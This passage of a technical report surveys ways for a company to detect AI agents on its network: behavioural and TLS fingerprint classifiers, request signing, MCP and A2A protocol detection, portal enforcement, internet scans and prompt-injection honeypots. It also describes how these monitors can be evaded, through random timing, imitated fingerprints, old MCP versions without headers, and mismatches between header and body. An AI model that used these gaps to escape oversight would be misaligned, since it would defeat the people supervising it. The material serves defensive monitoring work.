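| Timing of requests | 9 | 85.7% | People, F1 of 0.54 |
| TLS and HTTP/2 | 36 | 76.7% | Gemini, F1 of 0 |
| HTTP headers | 35 | 82.0% | Gemini, F1 of 0 |
| Behaviour in the page | 108 | 100% | None |
| All of these | 188 | 100% | None |

The crawlers are missing from the last two rows because they don't run scripts in pages. Gemini's F1 of 0 means the classifier never recognised it from its handshake or headers alone, which closely resemble those of Claude and ChatGPT.

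### How far the 100% can be trusted

The perfect score comes from 210 visits, only 30 of them by people. Even with no false alarms in those 30 visits, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber correct ones in a company where few devices run agents.

The task probably made the classification easier. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 visits, whereas the people were told to complete every page. The features included which pages a visitor opened, so the classifier could use this difference, which would not exist on another site. All the participants also used the researchers' laptop, so the handshake and header features partly describe one computer. To address this, the researchers removed the features most likely to identify a visitor's machine or browser. The F1 score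 fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 for TLS and from 0.79 to 0.74 for headers, while the combined score stayed at 1.

The study's most important omission for a company is ordinary browser automation. Software testers run scripts that drive headless Chrome all day, and these scripts are the most likely to behave like a web agent. The study's three crawlers were easy to distinguish from agents because they don't use a browser. The researchers also didn't test the classifier on new versions of the agents, on agents missing from the training data or on a second website.

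Detecting agents quickly is also difficult. After three requests, the combined features gave an F1 of just over 0.6, averaged over the kinds of visitor. The handshake and headers contributed most of this performance, since behavioural evidence takes longer to accumulate. Timing alone gave an F1 of about 0.3 early in a visit.

### Recognising the model behind an agent

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) assume that a site already knows its visitor is an agent, and try to determine which language model controls it. They use only events inside the page, not handshakes or headers.

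The researchers gave 14 models the same 1,050 tasks, which involved answering questions with Wikipedia and finding products on Amazon. All the models worked through a harness called Midscene.js, a program that shows the model screenshots and turns its answers into clicks and keystrokes. From each run, the researchers calculated 41 features, such as the average pause between clicks, how far down the page the agent scrolled and how widely its clicks were spread. The best of five classifiers was XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

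Macro F1, the average over all 14 models, ranged from 73% to 79% across the four sets of tasks. The paper's headline figure, an F1 of up to 96%, is the score for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of those sets. The lowest score for any model was 45%, and guessing would give about 7%.

These results hold only under conditions close to those of the training data:

| Training data | Test data | Macro F1 |
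|---|---|---|
| One set of tasks | New tasks from the same set | 73–79% |
| One set of tasks | The other set on the same site | 41–56% |
| Both sets on a site | New tasks on the same site | 71–81% |
| One site | The other site | 26–30% |
| One harness, six models | The same harness | 80–83% |
| One harness, six models | A different harness | 10–21% |
| Both harnesses, six models | Either harness | 74–81% |

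A classifier trained on one harness did only about as well on the other as guessing, which gives about 17% with six models. A company therefore could not train the classifier on one agent product and use it to recognise the same model in another. The company would need labelled runs from each combination of model and harness, preferably collected on its own site. Training takes about three seconds, and roughly a third of the training runs were enough to come close to the best score.

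Models missing from the training data were difficult to detect. Lugoloobi and colleagues left out each model in turn and measured how well the classifier separated its runs from those of the remaining models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to recognise when included in training, but it scored as low as 0.38 when left out, and the classifier misclassified its runs as those of known models.

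Timing contributed most to the classification. Adding random pauses between actions lowered the score sharply, but retraining the classifier on runs with such pauses largely restored it. Identifying the model also requires observing the agent for some time. Macro F1 was 27% after ten events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

The researchers present this mainly as a danger to agents. A hostile site that recognises the model could plant instructions known to work against it. A company's approved agents reveal the same information to outside sites whenever they browse.

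### Using these signals on internal applications

A company controls the servers of its own wiki, expense system or customer database, so it can record the handshake and headers of every request to them without changing the pages. If HeadlessChrome appears in the expense system's log and no test suite uses that system, the company should find out which program sent the requests. The login usually shows whose account the program used.

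Signals from inside the page require a script on the page. Developers can add one to an application they maintain, but a company that rents an application from a vendor often has only the logs the vendor provides. The script also records how employees type and move the mouse, which is much more intrusive than reading headers.

Such a script needs to report early if the company wants to stop an agent during its visit. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, the script held back its data until the visitor left the page, switched tabs or produced 5,000 events, so that its own requests would not affect the measurements. The researchers suggest placing a harmless page in front of protected content and deciding there what to show the visitor. On an internal application, the start page could be that page, although the company could reach only a rough first verdict from three requests.

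Agents built into an employee's everyday browser are harder to recognise because they have that browser's handshake and normal headers. Neither study tested such an agent. Lugoloobi and colleagues cite concurrent research that used behaviour and network features together to distinguish products such as Comet and ChatGPT Atlas from people and from each other.

### Updates and borrowed fingerprints

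Fingerprints go out of date, much as catalogues of services do. When a library adds a cipher suite or an extension, its JA3 and JA4 codes change, and a sensor that has only the old codes no longer recognises the program. The same update can change the codes of both backup scripts and agents, so a new code doesn't indicate a new agent. A company can limit the problem by collecting codes again from its managed laptops after each major update, using endpoint software to confirm which program produced each code.

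A client can also present the fingerprint of another program, so a match with Chrome may come from Chrome or from a program imitating it. The same applies to headers. Imitating one layer often creates a contradiction with another, so it is worth comparing them. *Whose Agent Are You?* argues that imitating all four of its layers would take substantial resources, but leaves the experiment to future work.

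### Signed requests

Fingerprinting infers a client's identity from side effects, but an agent can also identify itself by signing its requests, which others cannot forge without its private key. Web Bot Auth adapts HTTP Message Signatures, an existing internet standard, for bots and agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group for it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft.

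The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which produces signatures, and publishes the public key, which lets anyone check them. A request then passes through these steps:

1. The agent adds a Signature-Agent header with the web address where its operator publishes the public keys.
2. In a Signature-Input header, it lists the parts of the request that it signs, the times at which the signature starts and expires, and an identifier for the key.
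3. It signs these parts and puts the result in a Signature header.
4. The site fetches the public keys from the address, unless it has a recent copy, and picks the one with the matching identifier.
5. The site checks the signature and the expiry time. If both are valid, it attributes the request to the address.

The signature must cover the site's host name or full address, as well as the agent's Signature-Agent entry. It need not cover the page or the type of request, and it covers the body only if the agent adds a checksum of it. If an agent signs only the minimum, anyone who obtains a copy of the request can reuse the signature for other pages on the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

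A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. It doesn't prove that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised it, and it doesn't identify the person the agent acts for. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide their users from the sites they visit. Cloudflare and the identity company Tools for Humanity proposed a separate framework for this problem in November 2026.

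### Who signs, and what a missing signature means

Adoption of request signing was partial in late 2026. The working group took on the draft on 1 September, according to the document history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), and the draft could still change. Google was signing some requests from Google-Agent, which fetches pages when a user asks. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google advised sites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses, reverse DNS and User-Agent headers. OpenAI signs the requests of its browsing agent Operator, according to *web-bot-auth*, a blog guide to the protocol.

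More companies have announced that they can check signatures. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* explains that Akamai's servers verify signatures for customers' sites, which then decide whether to admit the agent. The blog guide also lists Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel. Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents had passed 800 entries by November, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*, but the agents listed there don't necessarily sign their requests.

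These signatures are so far of limited use to a company looking for agents on its own network. Google's tests involve agents that run on Google's servers, so their requests to outside sites never cross the network the company is monitoring. A proxy that inspects traffic could read the Signature-Agent header of an agent on a laptop, but an unapproved home-made script is unlikely to send one.

Signatures could be more useful on internal applications. A company could give its approved agents signing keys and publish the matching public keys at an address it controls. The applications could then recognise those agents reliably, even when they share a TLS library with other programs. An unsigned request would still be ambiguous, because employees' browsers don't sign requests either. Meunier and Major state that a site learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature, because the sender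 may be a person, a simple script or an agent, and need not be hiding anything. Even Google-Agent signs only some of its requests. An unsigned request with HeadlessChrome in its headers deserves attention because of that header, not because the signature is missing.

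## Recognising the agent protocols MCP and A2A

Fingerprints and signatures describe the client that sends a request. A company that decrypts traffic can also examine the request itself. When an agent uses remote tools, its requests often follow a protocol made for agents. MCP connects agents to tools, and A2A (Agent2Agent) connects agents to one another. A backup script may use the same TLS library as an agent, but it is unlikely to use either protocol.

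### How MCP works

Model Context Protocol (2025) describes an architecture in which the host is the application that someone uses, such as Claude Code. The host runs one or more clients, each connected to one server. The server offers tools, such as one that searches a ticket system, and can also offer documents and prepared prompts. The server may be a small program on the same laptop or a service on the internet.

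Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a general format in which one program asks another to run a function. A request contains the name of the operation (the method), its parameters and an identifier. The response repeats the identifier so that the client can match it to the request. MCP defines its own methods, such as tools/list, which returns the server's tools, and tools/call, which runs one of them.

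Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) defines two standard ways to carry these messages. With the local transport, stdio, the client starts the server as a subprocess, and the two exchange lines of text through standard input and output. With the remote transport, Streamable HTTP, the server runs independently and the client sends each message as an HTTP POST request to a single address. The server answers with one JSON object or a stream of events that can include progress updates before the final result. Developers may also build their own transports.

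The specification recommends that clients support stdio whenever possible, so a company should expect many local servers, whose MCP messages never reach the network. A local server can still cause other traffic. If its tool searches an online ticket system, the server sends that system an ordinary API request with no trace of MCP in it.

### One tool call on the wire

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), part of the specification's July 2026 version, gives the example of an agent querying a database through a remote server. The table lists the parts of such a request that a sensor could match, assuming the server is at tools.example.com.

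| Part of the request | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Server name in the ClientHello | tools.example.com | The destination |
| HTTP method and path | POST /mcp | Little, because a server can use any path |
| Accept header | application/json and text/event-stream | The client accepts a single reply or a stream, as MCP requires on every POST |
| MCP-Protocol-Version header | 2026-07-28 | The client uses this version of MCP |
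| Mcp-Method header | tools/call | The client wants to run a tool, not just list the tools |
| Mcp-Name header | execute_sql | The tool |
| Mcp-Param-Region header | us-west1 | An argument that the server asks clients to copy into a header |
| "jsonrpc" and "id" in the body | 2.0 and 1 | The message is JSON-RPC, which other software also uses |
| "method" in the body | tools/call | The operation, in older versions too |
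| Client information in the body | ExampleClient 1.0.0 | The name and version that the client gives itself |
| Arguments in the body | us-west1; SELECT \* FROM users | The data that the agent sends to the tool |

Without TLS inspection, a sensor can read only the first row. With inspection, the client information can help identify the agent, although the client's developer chooses the name it contains, as with a User-Agent header.

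The four MCP headers in the table repeat values from the body. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains that before the July 2026 version, a gateway had to parse the body to learn whether a request listed the tools or ran one. Now it can read the operation and the tool's name from the headers. If the name contains characters that HTTP headers don't allow, the client encodes it in Base64, so a sensor must decode it before comparing it with a list.

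Counting tools/call requests can overstate how many tools an agent ran. When a server needs more input from the user, it returns a question, and the client repeats the request with the answer and a new identifier.

### How the version header changed

Older clients send fewer of these fields. MCP names its versions by date:

| Version | MCP-Protocol-Version header | Other features a sensor can use |
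|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | Undefined | An older transport, in which the client opens an event stream with a GET request |
| 2025-03-26 | Undefined | Streamable HTTP; the server may assign a session identifier, which the client repeats in a header |
| 2025-06-18 | On all requests after initialisation | The same session header |
| 2025-11-25 | On all requests after initialisation | The same session header |
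| 2026-07-28 | On every POST | Mcp-Method on every request; Mcp-Name on requests that run a tool, read a document or fetch a prompt |

The June 2025 version of MCP introduced the header requirement (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025), and the November version kept it. In both, the client first sends an initialize request, which lacks the header because the client and server use this request to agree on a protocol version.

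The July 2026 version removed initialisation and sessions. Any copy of a server can now answer any request without the copies sharing storage (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request therefore has to state its own version, and even the first one contains the header.

The new rules also require servers to reject a request if a required header is missing or contradicts the body, but a server that supports clients from before June 2025 may accept a request without the version header. Someone who writes both the client and the server can ignore these rules.

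Traffic using older MCP versions will not disappear quickly. Servers built with the official Ruby library support both the new version and the older ones with no extra configuration, according to the library's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions*. A client that supports both may try a modern request first and fall back to `initialize` if the server doesn't understand it. Such a client sends the version header in its first request, so a sensor can recognise it even when the server supports only older versions.

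### Three detectors compared

A company can look for MCP in names, in request bodies or in headers. Cloudflare has published instructions or products for all three.

| Detector | What it needs | What it misses | What it wrongly matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mcp" in the host name or path | DNS or handshake logs for host names; TLS inspection for paths | Servers at ordinary addresses, such as tools.example.com/api | Unrelated names that contain the letters; web pages about MCP |
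| JSON-RPC method names in the body | TLS inspection and a scan of request bodies | Methods missing from the list; names beyond the scanned part of the body | Uploaded logs or examples of MCP messages; other JSON-RPC software with a method of the same name |
| MCP-Protocol-Version header | TLS inspection | Clients that use versions before June 2025; the initialize request; custom clients without the header | Very little, because the header's name is specific to MCP |

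Cloudflare's first method, described in *Detect MCP traffic in Gateway logs*, lets administrators search up to 30 days of web proxy logs for host names that contain "mcp" and paths that contain /mcp or /sse. The search can find past connections, which a newly installed header check can't. But it would also match mcpherson.edu, and many unrelated applications use /sse for event streams. Gerstenhaber and Johnson, in *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it*, call such accidental matches unlikely but report having seen them. They consider MCP servers at addresses without these terms "not uncommon", so missed servers are probably the larger problem.

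The same tutorial checks the request body with ten text patterns in Cloudflare's data loss prevention, a scanner that normally looks for sensitive content in outgoing requests. The scanner reads only the first 1,024 bytes of a POST body. In the specification's examples, the method name comes before the parameters and falls well within this limit. JSON doesn't fix the order of fields, though, so a client that writes long arguments first could push the method name past the limit.

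The patterns also show how a list of protocol fields can go out of date. Two match initialisation messages, which the July 2026 version removed. Another matches a field called protocolVersion, but no longer works because the new version adds a prefix to the field's name. The pattern for tools/call still works. Administrators should check the tutorial's sample code before using it, because the step that should create the patterns sends a blocking rule instead, and the code applies a checksum for payment card numbers to every pattern.

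The version header is the best of the three for current clients. Its main gap is the initialize request, which doesn't include it. A body scan can fill this gap by looking for "initialize" in the method field. The request also lists both reply types in its Accept header, and few other programs would send this combination.

The Accept header is too common to identify MCP on its own. Fortinet's *MCP Protocol* describes how the FortiWeb web firewall recognises MCP by the type text/event-stream in a request or response. Many model services stream their answers in the same format, so on a company's outgoing traffic this test would also match plain chats. FortiWeb avoids most of these false matches because it sits in front of MCP servers and checks only the addresses that an administrator enters.

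None of these documents reports a measured error rate. Even a perfect MCP detector would flag some programs that aren't agents and miss some agents. A developer's test program can call MCP tools without using a model, and many agents do most of their work without MCP. Claude Code and Codex mostly run commands and handle files on the laptop, and an agent that does only this sends no MCP requests.

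### Cloudflare's detector of August 2026

Cloudflare added a header check to Gateway, its web proxy for companies, in August 2026. PPC Land's *Cloudflare Gateway blocks MCP calls that bypass approved portals* (2026) dates the announcement to 14 August. The check works as follows:

1. Cloudflare's program on an employee's device sends the device's traffic to Gateway.
2. Gateway decrypts the traffic, unless the company has exempted the destination.
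3. If a request contains the MCP-Protocol-Version header, Gateway marks it as MCP.
4. Gateway records the mark in its logs, and administrators can write rules that allow or block marked requests.

A dashboard then lists the MCP servers that employees contact and the employees who send the most requests. An administrator can start with a busy server that nobody recognises and look up who uses it.

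Cloudflare's descriptions differ on what the detector examines. Gerstenhaber and Johnson mention only the header, while Cloudflare's *Gateway* (2026), the product's changelog, adds "payload characteristics" without specifying them. If the detector does read payloads, it might also recognise initialize requests. The changelog labels the feature a beta that may change. Gerstenhaber and Johnson also announced plans for rules about individual tools.

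Cloudflare acknowledges that Gateway can't detect calls to local servers, traffic that the company exempts from inspection, or connections that never pass through Gateway, such as those from a laptop that is on another network and doesn't have Cloudflare's program. Gateway may also miss custom transports and clients that don't follow the specification.

The header is missing from an older client's first request, but no tool has run at that point and the next request contains the header, so Gateway can still block the client before its first tool call. Clients that use versions from before June 2025 are a bigger problem, because they don't have to include the header in any request.

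### Unapproved servers and unapproved paths

A recognised MCP connection may be one the company allows. Gerstenhaber and Johnson distinguish two ways a connection can break the company's rules. One is shadow MCP, in which an employee connects an agent to a server the company has not approved, perhaps because a colleague recommended it. The security team then doesn't know what tools the server offers or what data the agent sends it.

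The other problem is portal bypass, where an agent connects directly to a server that the company has approved only for use through a portal. The portal is a gateway that checks who the user is, offers a selected set of tools and records their use. Suppose a company approves the MCP server of its ticket system, and the portal offers the tool for searching tickets but not the one for deleting them. If an employee enters the server's own address in Claude Code, the agent bypasses the portal and may get both tools. The log shows the host name of an approved service, so checking it against a list of approved servers would not reveal the bypass.

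With a required gateway, one rule covers both cases. All approved MCP traffic must go through the portal, so any other MCP request from a company device breaks the rule, whatever server it contacts. In Cloudflare's version, Gateway blocks any MCP request that doesn't come from the portal. It identifies the portal's own requests by a label it adds when they pass through. Cloudflare added this routing in March 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026), and an administrator has to turn it on.

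This makes an alarm easier to interpret. Any direct connection is a violation, so the analyst doesn't have to work out whether an unfamiliar server is harmless. But the rule still depends on recognising MCP, so it may miss a request without the version header.

The company can also close this gap by having approved servers refuse direct connections. A server can, for example, accept requests only from the portal's IP addresses or require a login that only the portal can provide. This also blocks old clients and laptops outside the company network. It works for servers the company runs and for vendors that offer such settings. Unapproved servers accept anyone their owners allow, so the network rule remains the main control for them.

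A strict rule can also block legitimate work. When Gerstenhaber and Johnson announced the feature, Cloudflare's portals could not reach MCP servers on private networks and did not support some providers' login methods. A company that needs such servers would have to make exceptions. It can first log direct MCP connections without blocking them to see who would be affected.

A gateway could block a single tool, such as one that deletes tickets, by reading the Mcp-Name header, but this is reliable only if the server checks the header against the body. Servers must do this under the July 2026 version. Under older versions nobody checks, so a request could name the search tool in the header and run the delete tool in the body. The draft edition of Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* therefore advises gateways that rely on such headers to reject requests that give an older protocol version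 or no version. This would block many older clients, so a company might prefer to read the body of their requests.

### A2A

A2A lets one agent give a task to another, which may belong to a different company. Google published the protocol in 2025 and later transferred it to the Linux Foundation.

In A2A, an agent that accepts tasks publishes an agent card, a JSON document that lists its name, address, skills and login requirements. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, which has a role (user or agent) and one or more parts, such as text or a file. The receiving agent either answers directly or creates a task with an identifier and a state, such as working or completed. The first agent can then ask for updates on the task.

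The card is the easiest part to recognise, because the specification gives it a standard path, /.well-known/agent-card.json. Early versions used /.well-known/agent.json. A request for this path is a more specific sign than a request for a path containing /mcp, which is only a convention. But a crawler or security scanner may fetch the card without sending any task, and an agent that already has the card in its configuration doesn't need to fetch it.

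When A2A messages use JSON-RPC, a body scan works as it does for MCP, but the method names depend on the version. Version 0.3 uses names such as message/send and tasks/get, while version 1.0 uses SendMessage and GetTask. A2A can also run over gRPC, another format for calls between programs, or over plain HTTP requests, where the path shows the operation and a search for JSON-RPC finds nothing. Version 1.0 defines an A2A-Version header, which a sensor could use like MCP's, but older clients don't send it.

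All of these signs except the host name require TLS inspection. Cloudflare's August detector covers only MCP, so a company using Gateway to find A2A traffic would need to set up its own search for the card's path or the method names. An A2A request is only indirect evidence that the device that sent it is running an agent. The protocol is meant for agents, but an ordinary program can use it to send a task to a remote agent without running a model itself.

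### What TLS inspection costs

Most of the evidence in this section is available only to a company that decrypts its employees' traffic. The company does this with a proxy that presents its own certificate in place of the site's, and it configures employees' devices to accept the proxy's certificate. Some programs keep a separate list of trusted certificates and reject the proxy's until an administrator changes their settings. Others use certificate pinning, which means they accept only a particular certificate or key for a site, so they reject the proxy's certificate even on a correctly configured laptop and the connection fails.

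The company then has to choose between blocking the program and exempting its destination from inspection. Exempting a host for one program usually exempts it for all programs. If a company stops inspecting a software vendor's domain so that a pinned desktop application works, it can no longer recognise an agent that uses an MCP server on the same domain. Companies also exempt some sites, such as banks and health services, to protect employees' privacy.

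Inspection also takes computing power and can interfere with streaming. MCP servers may send a long answer piece by piece, and some streams stay open so that the server can report changes. A proxy that waits for a complete response before scanning would delay long answers and never finish scanning the open streams. The MCP specification recommends that servers signal to proxies not to buffer event streams. Fortinet says FortiWeb checks each message as it arrives, which avoids the wait.

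The biggest drawback is that the proxy reveals far more to the company than which agents are running. Tool call arguments and results can contain source code or customer records, and the authorisation header contains the credential that gives access to the server. Anyone who can read the proxy's full logs could see this data, and an intruder who obtained them might be able to reuse the credentials.

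Recognising MCP requires little of this content. A proxy could check for the version header, record the time, user, host and operation, and discard the rest. The tool name is usually harmless to keep as well. But when an agent reads a document, the Mcp-Name header contains the document's address, which can be a full file path. The Mcp-Param headers contain arguments. Companies that keep only headers to protect privacy should therefore decide which ones to keep.

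Body scans need stricter settings. Cloudflare's scanner masks sensitive matches in its logs by default, but an administrator can have it keep a quarter of each match or the full text. That setting also applies to other sensitive data near the match that triggered the rule, so an administrator who keeps full text to investigate MCP alerts may also collect customers' card numbers.

### Announcing agents in the TLS handshake

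Companies could decrypt less traffic if agents identified themselves before encryption begins. Sohail proposes using ALPN (Application-Layer Protocol Negotiation), the ClientHello field in which a client lists the protocols it can use inside the connection. The h2 in a JA4 code comes from this field. An MCP client would add a value such as mcp/1.0 or agent/rpc, which a gateway could recognise without decrypting the connection. The company could then block these connections, send them through the portal or limit inspection to them. Sohail proposes this after finding that intrusion detection tools raised almost no alarms about simulated MCP traffic.

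Sohail says MCP specification maintainers and intrusion detection vendors would have to coordinate. Agent developers would also need to send the new value, and many of them use general network libraries that fill in the ALPN field automatically. Servers, or the CDNs in front of them, may have to change too. ALPN normally selects a version of HTTP, and MCP runs on top of HTTP, so a standard would have to define which version mcp/1.0 implies. Alternatively, clients could list the new value next to h2. Existing servers would ignore it and choose h2, but a sensor could still read it in the client's list.

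The announcement would apply to a whole connection, so if a program sends both MCP calls and ordinary API requests to one host over the same connection, they would share the label. Encrypted Client Hello would hide the announced value along with the server name, because both are in the encrypted inner message. Where the value is readable, everyone on the path can read it, including the operator of a hotel's wireless network, who would learn that a guest's laptop runs an agent.

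An agent that someone wants to hide would not send the value, so its connection would look like any other HTTPS connection. Popular MCP servers could refuse clients that don't announce themselves, much as they must now reject requests without the required headers. That would create pressure for ordinary agents to send the value, including unapproved ones whose users never thought about hiding them. It would not affect an agent that connects to its owner's private server or one that uses no remote MCP server.

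## Active probing for agents, tool servers and local models

Passive monitoring finds only what sends traffic past a sensor. A proxy's logs won't show an MCP server that nobody has called this month, or one whose callers bypass the proxy. Active probing can find these servers, as well as local models, because a listening service answers requests. A company can also try to expose the agents themselves by planting content that a language model would act on but a script or a person would not.

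### What a reply proves

An MCP probe imitates the start of an ordinary session. Cruz, in *It’s 2 AM*, gives the messages that the security company Bitsight used in a scan of the internet:

1. The scanner sends a POST request to a likely path, such as /mcp. The body names the initialize method, a version of MCP, the features the scanner supports and a name for the scanner.
2. An MCP server replies with the version it will use, its capabilities (such as tools or prompts) and its own name.
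3. The scanner requests the list of tools, without running any of them.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) treats a server as confirmed only if it returns HTTP 200 and a valid result containing both a protocol version and capabilities. For the older MCP transport, the scanner first opens an event stream at /sse, waits for the server to send a session address, and sends the initialize request to that address.

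Servers that support only the July 2026 version of MCP do not answer `initialize`. To find them, a scanner has to send `server/discover`, a request from the new version that returns a server's supported versions and capabilities. The MCP scans described below all predate this version.

One GET request for the agent card is enough to detect an A2A agent. Ollama, which runs models locally, usually listens on port 11434 and returns its installed models at /api/tags and its version at /api/version. Other local model servers use other ports, but many share the path /v1/models. The SANS Internet Storm Center suggests requesting this path from outside the network to find exposed servers.

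| Reply | What it shows |
|---|---|
| MCP result with a version and capabilities | An MCP server is running and answers strangers |
| The same, but with no tools, documents or prompts | An MCP server is running, but may offer nothing or show its tools only after login |
| Login error | Something protected is there, which may or may not be MCP |
| JSON-RPC error | The software uses JSON-RPC; it may be an MCP server that doesn't support this version |
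| Web page or "not found" | No MCP server at this path, though one may be at another |
| No reply | Very little: the device may be asleep, slow or behind a firewall |
| Valid agent card | The host advertises an agent, which may no longer be running |
| Model list on port 11434 | Ollama is running and has these models installed |

### MCP servers exposed on the internet

The published scans cover the public internet, not company networks, but they show how well the probes work. MCP servers have no fixed port, and hundreds of millions of web services are too many to test quickly, so most researchers first collect likely candidates. Bitsight chose them by host names containing "mcp" and by telltale response headers, then tried three common paths on each (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Goldberg, in *Exposing the Unseen*, used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected services. Censys, which also indexes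 such services, began running a probe in April 2026 and describes it in *MCP Servers on the Internet*.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the best-documented scan in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They searched Shodan and FOFA, a similar search engine, for MCP headers, method names and host names, excluding ordinary web pages. Of the 28,715 candidates they found, 7,973 answered an initialize request correctly.

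| Scan | Source of candidates | Confirmed | Login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz | Host names, headers, common paths | About 1,000 | Counted only servers without authorisation |
| Goldberg | Shodan | 1,862 | All 119 checked by hand listed their tools without a login |
| Censys | Its own internet scans | 12,520 services at 8,758 addresses | No share reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | Shodan and FOFA | 7,973 | 40.55% had none |
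| Padilla | Eleven sources, including certificate logs and MCP directories | 640 over four runs | 91.8% of the 414 tested had no OAuth |

Two of Zhou's colleagues checked 100 of the confirmed servers by hand and found one false positive, a JSON-RPC service whose reply resembled MCP. With this sample size, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 5%. The check doesn't show how many servers the scan missed. Censys had over 21,000 servers in its data by 6 May, so the other counts are probably far too low.

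The two studies' login figures measure different things. Zhou and colleagues found that 69.55% of the servers they scanned lacked OAuth, a standard way for users to grant a program access to their accounts. A server without OAuth may still require a password-like token or an API key, and many of these servers had another form of login. Padilla's third run found 464 servers, of which 106 (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential. The true share of open servers may be lower than either study's figure, because servers that reject unknown clients before the handshake are harder to confirm and may be missed.

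Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, so an open server isn't necessarily a serious exposure. But one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records with names, addresses and phone numbers. Its owner had intended it for internal use, so a company scanning its own network could find similar servers before they become reachable from outside.

A company should scan by host name as well as by address. Censys found that 38.5% of the MCP services answered only when the request contained the right host name, because one address can serve many sites. The company's DNS records are a good source of these names.

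### Agent gateways and local models

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat applications. Its gateway, which receives instructions and provides a control page, listens on port 18789. Finding this gateway indicates an installed agent, whereas an MCP server or a model server is only something an agent could use.

By default, the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, but many users changed this setting to reach their agent from elsewhere. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* describes daily scans of the whole internet that found more than 30,000 distinct instances between 27 January and 8 February 2026. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 instances on 31 January, found by searching for the title of the control page. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses,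 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

These counts differ partly because Bitsight added up instances over thirteen days, Censys took a snapshot, and SecurityScorecard counted several instances at some addresses. Censys also searched only for control pages with one of the project's two older names in the title. The project had been renamed OpenClaw the day before, so the search would have missed any page that already had the new title.

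Most of the instances Censys found required a token, a secret that works like a password. But Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted a single letter as a token. Some users also put a proxy in front of the gateway on the same machine, so the gateway treats every visitor as local and may let anyone in.

For local models, *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scanned port 11434 across the IPv4 internet every day for a year. It found Ollama at 152,137 addresses in total and at 16,059 on the last day, 13 February 2026. Ollama has no built-in login. A normal installation accepts connections only from its own machine, but the official Docker image accepts them from other machines when started with the recommended command.

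Many of these servers were online only briefly. Xu and colleagues saw 26.4% of the addresses on only one day, and half for no more than five days. Padilla found that 41.6% of the MCP servers confirmed in one run were gone three days later. Some of the missing servers may have been slow, asleep or blocking the scanner, and an Ollama server may have moved to a new address. Even so, a company that scans weekly has a one-in-seven chance of finding a server that runs for a single day.

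Internet scans also count honeypots, which are fake or deliberately vulnerable systems that record what visitors do. Censys found an MCP server called prod-corp-mcp-server that seemed to offer database settings and API keys, but the data looked fabricated and the server was probably a honeypot. *Gotta catch 'em all* (2021) identified 21,855 honeypots of nine older kinds on the internet.

### What a scan of the company network misses

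Most agents are clients. A coding agent such as Claude Code opens connections to its model and tools but normally doesn't listen on a port. The local MCP servers it starts over stdio don't listen on one either, so a port scan misses them too.

A local server that does use a port may still accept connections only from its own machine. If a developer runs Ollama on a laptop with the default settings for a coding agent, a scanner elsewhere on the network gets no answer on port 11434, though a program on the laptop would. Network scans are therefore most likely to find services that someone deliberately shared or started with settings that opened them to the network.

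Finding a server also doesn't show that an agent uses it. The model Xu and colleagues saw most often, smollm2:135m, is a 271 MB download and too small for most agent work. The third most common, nomic-embed-text, turns text into numbers for searching and can't choose actions. An MCP server may be left over from a demonstration and have no callers. The company can check its flow records for devices that connect to the server, then investigate those devices.

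Probes received by the company's own machines are also evidence. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, if a web server that doesn't offer MCP receives a POST request to /mcp, the sender is searching for MCP servers. A request from inside the network could come from an intruder, the company's own scanner or an agent configured with the wrong address.

### Decoys with planted instructions

A honeypot extends this idea to a whole system. *Gotta catch 'em all* explains that ordinary users have no reason to contact a honeypot, so any visit is suspicious. But a visit alone doesn't show whether the visitor is a person, a script or an agent. To find out, researchers have planted text addressed to language models.

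*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes a decoy reached through SSH, the usual protocol for remote command lines. The decoy contained instructions for language models (a prompt injection), and Reworr analysed how quickly visitors responded. A script that sends prepared commands ignores such instructions, and a person can follow them but usually needs longer to read and type an answer, so a quick, correct response suggests a language model.

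In about three months, the project recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and found eight potential AI agents. If ordinary attempts had even a one-in-a-million chance of looking like an agent's, they would produce about eight such cases. Nobody knows who was behind the attempts, so neither the false-positive rate nor the number of missed agents can be calculated. The results show that agents were rare among the attackers the project could recognise in 2024, but they are weak evidence of how many there are today.

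Identifying the model behind an application is easier when the investigator can question it directly. LLMmap, a method from 2025, sends eight chosen questions and uses a trained classifier to recognise the model from its answers. A company could use it on an internal chatbot of unknown origin. It doesn't work on an agent that visits a decoy, because the decoy's owner can't question the model or read its answers.

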